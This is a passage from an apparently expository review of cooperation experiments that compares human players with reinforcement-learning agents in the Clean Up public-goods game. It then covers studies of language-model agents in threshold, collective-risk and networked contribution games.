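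In a questionnaire afterwards, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars, and 33% said the same of the single bar. They also said they cared more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 versus 1.8 on a seven-point scale).

The agents received an image of their surroundings and a number representing each member's recent cleaning. The two papers describe the anonymous condition differently. McKee and colleagues write that an agent received information only about others within nine squares, while Hughes and colleagues write that substantial noise was added to the numbers. The difference could affect what agents learn, because an agent eating far from the river would get no information about the others' cleaning if the range were limited, but would get an unreliable estimate if noise were added.

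### A reward for keeping up with the group

The researchers gave the agents an intrinsic motivation meant to represent a concern for reputation. It depends on a running total of each agent's recent cleaning. At every step the total shrinks by 3%, then grows by 1 if the agent cleans, so a contribution loses half its weight in about 23 steps. If $c$ is an agent's own total and $\bar c$ the group's average, the agent receives, in addition to its reward from the game,

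$$r_i = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c,\,0) - \beta\max(c - \bar c,\,0).$$

The researchers drew each agent's $\alpha$ from between 2.4 and 3.0 and its $\beta$ from between 0.16 and 0.20. The averages were about 2.71 and 0.18, so an agent loses about 15 times as much reward from being behind the group as from being ahead by the same amount.

Suppose the five totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an average of 3. The agent with a total of 1 receives a penalty of 2.71 × 2 = 5.42, and the agent with a total of 5 receives a penalty of 0.18 × 2 = 0.36. If we ignore the fading, one more contribution by the agent with the lowest total raises that total by 1 and the average by 0.2, which reduces its penalty by 2.17. The same contribution by the agent with the highest total would increase its penalty by 0.14.

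The reward encourages cleaning because it penalises an agent much more for cleaning less than the group average than for cleaning more. If an agent can't tell whether the average will be 2 or 4, a total of 2 brings an expected penalty of 2.71, and a total of 4 brings one of only 0.18. Cleaning more than the others probably will is therefore safer, and it raises the average they have to keep up with. However, an agent earns nothing for being ahead, and a group in which nobody cleans incurs no penalty. Hughes and colleagues interpret the reward as a nudge that helps the population discover cleaning.

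The example only compares the two penalties. Hughes and colleagues report that by the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. But with the amount of cleaning they observed, the formula would subtract about 7.6 points per step from an agent that hadn't cleaned recently, while agents earned only about 0.12 points per step. The researchers presumably rescaled the totals.

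### More cleaning when others could see it

The table gives averages per episode.

| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Group's total score | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

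All eight differences between conditions are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). In people, the F statistics range from 29 for turn-taking to 199 for cleaning. In agents, they range from 432 for territoriality to 2,030 for the total score.

People and agents changed in the same direction on every measure, but agents changed much more. Being identifiable raised cleaning by 18% in people and 41% in agents, and raised the total score by 25% in people and 78% in agents.

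Anonymous groups of people cleaned 85% as much as identifiable groups and earned 80% as much, so Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation is too strong.

One reason may be that even a selfish person could gain by cleaning if nobody else did. The researchers counted a person as cooperating in an episode if they cleaned for at least 76 steps. When no one in a group cooperated, each member ate about 110 apples on average, while a lone cooperator ate 150. When the other four members cooperated, a person ate 372 apples if they also cooperated and 466 if they did not. The temptation to free ride therefore depended on others cooperating, as in the volunteer's dilemma. People chose how much to clean, so differences in skill between cooperators and free riders may explain part of the gap in apples eaten.

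### Did people really take turns?

To measure turn-taking, the researchers recorded the order in which members entered the river to clean. Each entry scores 0.25 for every entry other members have made since that member's last one, up to a maximum of 1. A group's score is the average over all entries. A group scores 1 if its five members rotate in strict order, 0.25 if two alternate while the others eat, and 0 if only one member cleans.

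Groups can score well above 0 without any rotation. If each of the five members is equally likely to make each entry, the probability that $k$ entries by others separate a member's successive entries is $0.2 \times 0.8^k$. The expected score is then 0.59, almost the same as people's scores of 0.58 and 0.62. If members enter at random but nobody enters twice in a row, the expected score is 0.68. Only the identifiable agents, at 0.75, scored clearly above both expected values.

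People may still have taken turns to some extent. The score expected by chance is lower in groups where some members clean more often than others. For example, it is 0.54 if two members each make 30% of the entries, one makes 20% and two make 10% each. Comparing each group's sequence with shuffled versions of itself would show whether its members kept to an order.

The scores are better evidence that people shared the work. When only three members do all the cleaning, the score can reach at most 0.5 over a long episode, even if they rotate perfectly, so an average of 0.62 suggests that usually at least four of the five cleaned. Many of the Clean Up agents in earlier simulations instead divided into cleaners and eaters.

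Groups with higher turn-taking scores also earned more, by about 378 points for each 0.1 increase in human groups and 103 in groups of agents. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In this analysis, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 points that people gained from being identifiable and 124 of the 265 that agents gained. But a group with more willing cleaners would probably both score higher on turn-taking and earn more, even if the order of the turns made no difference. To find out whether turn-taking itself raised earnings, the researchers would have had to assign some groups to take turns.

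### Measuring territories

For each river square that anyone visited, the researchers counted how many members had been there. If all five members enter the river and together visit at least five squares, the territoriality score is

$$\frac{1}{\text{average number of members who visited each square}}.$$

By this formula, five territories score 1 if they are separate and 0.2 if they are identical, although the papers describe a score of 0 as complete overlap. A lone cleaner also scores 1, because nobody else visits the same squares.

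People's scores correspond to about 2.4 visitors per square when they were anonymous and 2.8 when they were identifiable, so they did not divide the river into separate territories in either condition. Identifiable groups may have scored lower on territoriality simply because they cleaned more, rather than because they changed their approach. Members who spend more time in the river visit more squares, which lowers the score even if they wander at random. If each of five members visits a random quarter of the river, the expected score is about 0.61, and if each visits a random half, it is about 0.39. This difference is larger than the one between the agents' two conditions.

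### Are turns easier to learn?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that people and agents took turns because turns are easier to discover than territories. An agent in the orchard can see a cleaner leave the river, and unless another agent takes over, pollution soon builds up and apples become scarce. This sequence is reliable, so agents can learn from it when to clean. To learn the value of territories, several agents would have to stay in separate parts of the river, which is unlikely while they are still moving at random. People don't start by moving at random, but they may have learned from video games to explore the whole map.

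Hughes and colleagues use this idea to redefine focal points, the solutions that stand out to people who can't communicate. Standard game theory has trouble with focal points because the payoffs don't include what makes a solution stand out. The researchers propose that an equilibrium is a focal point for a population of learners if it is the easiest one for them to learn. This is easier to measure because researchers can train the same kind of agent many times and record which equilibrium it reaches. The focal point may change with the agents' vision, memory or method of exploration.

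There is some evidence for this from another game. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), a review of such simulations, describes a berry-planting game like the one in Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations. The agents settled on bright colours more often than dull ones. Bright pixels enter a neural network as larger numbers, which speeds up learning, so a feature with no effect on the payoffs influenced which convention emerged.

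For Clean Up, the explanation remains a hypothesis. The researchers trained only one population in each condition, so the 24 groups they tested were not 24 independent attempts to learn the game. They could test the explanation by starting each agent in a different part of the river, or by dividing the river with walls, to see whether territories appear.

The agents in the orchard also can't tell from a cleaner's departure which of them should clean next. The reputation reward may determine this, because the agent that has cleaned least recently tends to be furthest behind the average and has the most to gain by cleaning. If so, turn-taking depends on this reward as well as on a reliable signal.

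The lack of territories may also have a simpler explanation. Cleaning one part of the river benefits everyone, so an agent has little reason to defend it, whereas an agent that keeps others out of an orchard can harvest all of its fruit. According to Hertz and colleagues, agents in a game about overharvesting learned to drive others away from their part of the map, and people in similar experiments divided the space into equal regions when they could talk but not punish.

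People showed little sign of learning to cooperate during the experiment. Human groups earned about as much in the seventh episode of a condition as in the first, whichever condition they played first. Their behaviour did change, since their turn-taking and territoriality scores differed between the first and second halves of the session. But if taking turns was easier for people to learn, they probably did much of that learning before the experiment or in the tutorials.

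### How much the reward determines

The agents' reward penalises having permanent cleaners. If one of the five agents does all the cleaning and has a total of 15, the average is 3, so by the formula the cleaner loses 2.16 at each step and each of the others loses 8.13. If each of the five has a total of 3, none of them loses anything. The experiment therefore can't show that learners generally prefer sharing the work to specialising.

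The reputation reward penalises even slow turn-taking, because an agent's cleaning total loses 95% of its value after 100 steps without cleaning. Two agents that swapped jobs halfway through an episode would do equal amounts of work, but one's total would be far below the other's most of the time. Hertz and colleagues point out that a group can save travelling time by having some members clean more than others. The reward penalises this unequal division of cleaning even when it would produce more apples.

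The reward, however, doesn't penalise agents for all eating until the apples run out and then all cleaning together, or for each cleaning an equal amount in its own territory. Agents have to learn from their apple harvests to clean at different times, which keeps the river clean while others harvest. The turn-taking score of 0.75 is therefore partly learned, although the reward already favoured frequent cleaning by every member.

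The two papers by members of the research team also interpret the reward differently. Hughes and colleagues describe it as competitive altruism, in which individuals try to appear more generous than others because a good reputation may benefit them later. Hertz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the experiment, describe it as an aversion to deviating from the group in either direction. The second description fits the formula better, because an agent that cleans more than average is penalised slightly and never rewarded for it.

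Agents also didn't have to discover that cleaning counts as a contribution, because the designers built this into their observations and reward. Hughes and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest that agents could instead learn norms from each other's sanctions, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' simulations, if selection between groups removed harmful norms. The comparison with people is still reasonable in this respect, because the tutorials and on-screen bars also showed people what counted.

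### Other explanations for the effect of anonymity

Hughes and colleagues argue that other motivations used in Clean Up, such as inequity aversion and social value orientation, would not reproduce the effect of anonymity because those motivations don't depend on who did what. They infer this from how the models work, and did not train agents with the other motivations in both conditions or fit those models to the human data.

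The reputation reward doesn't depend on who did what either, only on an agent's own total and the group's average. Anonymity affects it by making that average less accurate. Inequity-averse agents might also cooperate less if their information about what the others had earned were equally poor.

For people, the identifiable condition changed several things at once. They could recognise each other, compare their contributions with everyone else's and be judged for them. Players could fine each other in both conditions, losing 4 points themselves and deducting 40 from the target, but the colours and bars made free riders easier to identify. In the questionnaire, people said they were more concerned about others' opinions when they were identifiable, which supports reputation as a motive. But fear of fines or a wish to match the group could also have increased cleaning. A third condition, with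 identical avatars and a single bar for the group's average, could separate the effect of knowing the average from that of being recognised.

The researchers chose the strengths of the two penalties rather than estimating them from people's behaviour, so the model makes only qualitative predictions. Its four correct predictions are also not independent. When more members clean more often, the group tends to earn more, score higher on turn-taking and score lower on territoriality. A model that gave its agents a different motivation might therefore match all four if it got the amount of cleaning right.

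Hughes and colleagues argue that researchers should collect reliable facts about human behaviour and compare models by how many of those facts they predict. They say no other model has yet reproduced the difference between the two conditions, but they don't claim that theirs is the only model that could reproduce the results, or that reputation is necessarily what motivated people. Researchers could make a stronger comparison by fitting models of several motivations to people's behaviour in one condition and testing their predictions in the other.

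### Comparisons in other games

In an earlier comparison, agents matched people's average results but not their behaviour over time. *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (2018) tested reinforcement learners in Battle of the Exes, the game about former partners and two coffee shops. In one set of results, fairness was 0.61 for both people and agents when players chose simultaneously, and 0.69 for both when they could respond to each other's movements. But a pair can divide the rewards fairly without settling into a stable pattern of turns, and the stability scores differed widely, at 0.61 for people and about 1.18 for agents.

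*The Coordination Gap* (2026) also treats alternation as a pattern over time. It notes that people take turns in this game far more often when they can see each other move. In Clean Up, players could always see others nearby, so its two conditions do not test this effect.

The kitchen experiments also compared people with learning agents in a game with a map. But the players shared a reward, so those results can't confirm the effect of reputation in Clean Up.

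Other studies have combined people and learning agents without comparing them as players of the same public-goods game. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), deep reinforcement learners traded wood and stone in simulations, and people then played a related game for 150 trials with a simulated market or simulated agents. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) studied groups of four people who received money from a common pool and chose how much to return. Its first experiment had 640 participants. The learning agent's role was to allocate the money, and the researchers trained it with simulated players that had learned to imitate people's choices. This method starts from human data, whereas the Clean Up agents began with no experience and learned from rewards chosen by researchers.

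## Experiments with language-model agents

The Clean Up agents that were compared with human players needed 100 million steps of training. An agent built on a large language model can read the rules and play sensibly from the first round. It also has habits learned from human text, which may help a group coordinate or may not suit the game.

Some researchers use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on rewards from a public-goods game. Others only describe the game in a prompt and record the models' choices. A prompted agent can respond to earlier rounds because the prompt lists them, but playing doesn't change the underlying model.

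### Training models that work in sequence

Liang, Qu and colleagues presented a training framework called MAC-SPGG in *Everyone Contributes!* at the AAMAS conference in May 2026. Three small models, Qwen3-8B, LLaMA 3.1-8B and SmolLM2-1.7B, work on the same problem in a fixed order. Each writes one answer after reading either the previous answer or all the earlier ones. The last model's answer is the group's answer.

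A model contributes by writing a good answer, and its cost $\ell_i$ is the computation this takes. If $c_i$ is the quality of model $i$'s answer, $C$ the quality of the group's answer and $B$ the standard it has to meet, the model's reward is

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}[C<B] + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C .$$

The first three terms form a threshold public-goods game, with a shared return $\rho C$ and a penalty $P$ for everyone if the group misses the threshold. The last term rewards each model for the quality of its own answer, in proportion to the group's success. If $\gamma$ is 1.5, $B$ is 0.85 and the group scores 0.9, a model whose own answer scored 0.9 receives 1.43 from this term, and one whose answer scored 0.5 receives 0.79.

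Liang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each model's choice is best at every point in the sequence. The argument works backwards from the last model. If higher quality always increases that model's net payoff, it will produce the highest quality it can. Given this, the same reasoning applies to the model before it, and so on back to the first.

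One of the theorem's conditions is that $\rho/n$ exceeds the highest marginal cost of quality. This corresponds to a return above 1 in the linear game, where even a selfish player contributes everything. The theorem therefore describes how to remove the dilemma, not how selfish agents might overcome it. The proof in the 2025 version of *Everyone Contributes!* also adds up the three models' scores, although only the last answer counts in practice. In a numerical example in that version, which allows contributions of zero, the first model contributes 0.267 of the maximum and the other two contribute everything.

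According to the 2025 version, each language model has a small separate network that learns to choose six settings, such as how random the model's wording is and how long its answer can be. Training on summarising news articles changed these networks but not the language models themselves. Liang and colleagues then tested the groups on writing Python code (HumanEval), general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and summarising (SummEval).

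| System | Code, % | Knowledge, % | Mathematics, % | Summaries, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each task | 72.6 | 70 | 92 | 4.68 |
| Majority vote | – | 71 | 84 | – |
| Debate between models | – | 66 | 86 | – |
| Models with a coordinator (ECON) | 70.7 | 64 | 89 | 4.59 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing the previous answer | 67.1 | 75 | 95 | 4.45 |
| MAC-SPGG, seeing all earlier answers | 73.8 | 69 | 93 | 4.73 |

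The highest score on each of the four tasks comes from one of the two versions of MAC-SPGG, but neither version leads on all four, and the margins over the best single model are small. The knowledge test had only 100 questions, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Removing the mechanism had a larger effect. In mathematics, three copies of Qwen scored 94–95% with it and 74–77% without it. But a single copy scored 89%, so most of the gain offset what the models lost by working in sequence. Researchers could test whether the public-goods reward matters by comparing it with training that aims only to improve the final answer in the same settings.

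The models have different jobs because the designers arranged them in a sequence, and the last job matters most. When the smallest model went last, the group scored 61–72% in mathematics, compared with 90–96% in any other order. Three copies of Qwen did about as well as the best mixed groups, so the method doesn't depend on having different models.

Other researchers have changed the language model's parameters. In *ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B first imitated OpenAI's o3 to learn how much effort to invest, and then learned by reinforcement which partners to choose. It did 35% better on a combined measure of rule-following and cooperation than it did with a standard training method. The training also rewarded choices similar to o3's, so some of that cooperation was copied from o3.

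*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the finding that standard multi-agent training of small networks often ends in defection. It trains language models with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for the other player's learning. The trained models earned higher combined rewards in three two-player dilemmas, and greedy opponents couldn't easily exploit them.

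### Prompted models facing a shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma with five commercial models. The games used the rules of the original human experiment, in which six players with 40 units each have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. The researchers varied the risk of loss from 0 to 100%.

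The group does best if nobody pays when the risk is below 50%, and if payments total exactly 120 (for example, 20 each) when it is above 50%. At zero risk, paying can't benefit anyone. The table shows results for groups of six copies of the same model. The last column used a version of the prompt that told each agent only its own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Groups reaching the target, all risks | Share of best possible payoff lost | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk, selfish goal stated |
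|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 26% | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 21% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 25% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 57% | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 80% | 37.4 | 36.7 |

All the models except Grok paid about 20 units at every risk above zero, whereas groups of people had succeeded much more often when the risk was high. Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero. A strong dislike of risk can't explain this, though it might make it reasonable to pay 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything.

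When the researchers asked Claude, Gemini and GPT separately whether paying or keeping would earn more on average, the models usually answered correctly at both low and high risk, but their payments barely changed between the two risk levels.

Success rates do not capture large differences in welfare. Gemini and Grok reached the target every time, but Grok's agents kept contributing long after they had reached it. Qwen's agents typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, leaving the pool at 108. With a 90% risk of losing what they had left, each could expect to keep only 2.2 units, compared with 20 if they had all contributed 2 units in the last round too.

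### Do they adjust to their partners?

Copies of one agent may look well coordinated because they all have the same habit. Huynh and colleagues therefore put single agents with five scripted partners and calculated the best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, with three options per round. The best response is to contribute nothing both when the partners never contribute, because one agent can't reach the target alone, and when they always contribute 4, because they reach it without help.

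An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to pay in early rounds. The researchers therefore separated payments made before the outcome was certain from those made after. An agent that pays 2 units a round can be certain of the outcome after six rounds with either kind of partner.

| Model | Paid before, partners never pay | Paid before, partners always pay 4 | Paid after, partners never pay | Paid after, partners always pay 4 |
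|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

The first three models did adjust, since they nearly always stopped paying once further payments were useless. Qwen and Grok kept paying, and Qwen paid most when its partners paid nothing. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt listed everyone's payments but not the total. Agents played the best response in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best response was the equal share they usually paid anyway.

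For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in payments, and risk explained at most 5%. For an agent that always played the best response, risk would explain half of it.

When different models play together, an equal split fails if any agent underpays. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent missed the target in 19 of 30 games, usually because Qwen skipped the last payment. Grok's overpayment made up for such gaps and let others pay less. GPT paid 10.5 units instead of 20 when it played with five Grok agents. These groups divided the work unequally, but largely because the models had different habits.

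Huynh and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to models that earned more, a process that does not require any agent to learn. When the whole population was one group of six, Qwen did best, since whoever contributes least in a group always earns the most. With larger populations in randomly mixed groups, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk.

The agents had little reason to develop roles in this game, because six players who each contribute 2 units a round reach the target exactly. A volunteer's dilemma would better test whether language models can establish roles, because players waste effort if they all volunteer.

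### When seeing others reduces contributions

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (November 2026), Ilami and Heydari examined what happens when agents can see more of each other's past contributions. Groups of ten agents, all running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, played for 20 rounds without exchanging messages. By default, each agent knew its own history and the group's result in the previous round. Ilami and Heydari added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

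In the linear game, agents had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned half a token to every member. Welfare, which gave later rounds less weight, was 9,299 without links and 5,514 when all agents could see each other. Under the payoff formula, these figures correspond to average contributions of about 66% and 29% of the tokens.

The agents copied each other. An agent's next contribution was about 0.38 tokens higher for each extra token contributed, on average, by the agents it could see, after allowing for its own last contribution and those of the agents it couldn't see. This copying mostly spread low contributions, though it could in principle have spread generosity. In the simulations, by contrast, Q-learners that could observe their neighbours learned to contribute because it brought them later rewards.

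In the threshold game, the group had to contribute 800 tokens in total, after which it received 400 tokens in every remaining round. Seeing others might help a group reach the threshold, but it can also spread free riding. Welfare fell from 3,628 without links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Results varied most between runs at intermediate numbers of links, so the recovery is uncertain. A group that contributed everything until it reached the threshold and then stopped would score over 5,400.

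Welfare also depended on which agents could see each other. With 40 links, welfare in the linear game was 8,870 when a few agents had many links and 6,189 when the group consisted of two tight clusters with a weak connection between them. The clustered network also had the lowest welfare in the threshold game (3,110, compared with 3,567). Ilami and Heydari suggest that low contributions take hold within a cluster because its members see too little of the rest of the group. This explanation is tentative because they compared only four networks, which differed in several ways at once.

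### How much depends on the prompt and the model

In their first prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account", said that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Replacing the moral language with neutral wording hardly changed payments at zero risk, except that Claude paid slightly less. Stating a selfish goal nearly eliminated these payments in Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced them in Qwen. Paying when there is nothing to gain may therefore be a guess about what the user wants. With the selfish goal, GPT began to respond to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, while Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at both.

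Other results depended more on the prompt. Without the hints about an equal split, Qwen paid 34.7 units instead of 18.4 and began to reach the target. Grok's payments fell from 35.1 to 20.6 under one rewording that left the rules unchanged. The experiments with scripted partners and mixed groups used only the original prompt, so their results could also change with a different one.

The language of the prompt can also affect contributions. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a three-player linear game in English and Vietnamese. Contributions rose with the multiplier in both languages, but fell faster over the rounds in Vietnamese. By the last rounds, the three players in a group usually made the same choice, mostly to keep their tokens. Agents prompted to be selfish contributed at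 most about 2% of the time.

Results for one model may not hold for another, even from the same company. Zhang and colleagues used a public-goods game in which agents also chose their groups. GPT-4o earned 45% of the highest possible total and o3 earned 88%, although each played only three games. Ilami and Heydari tested a single small model and say that their findings may not apply to others, but their explanation suggests first checking whether a newer model copies the contributions it sees.
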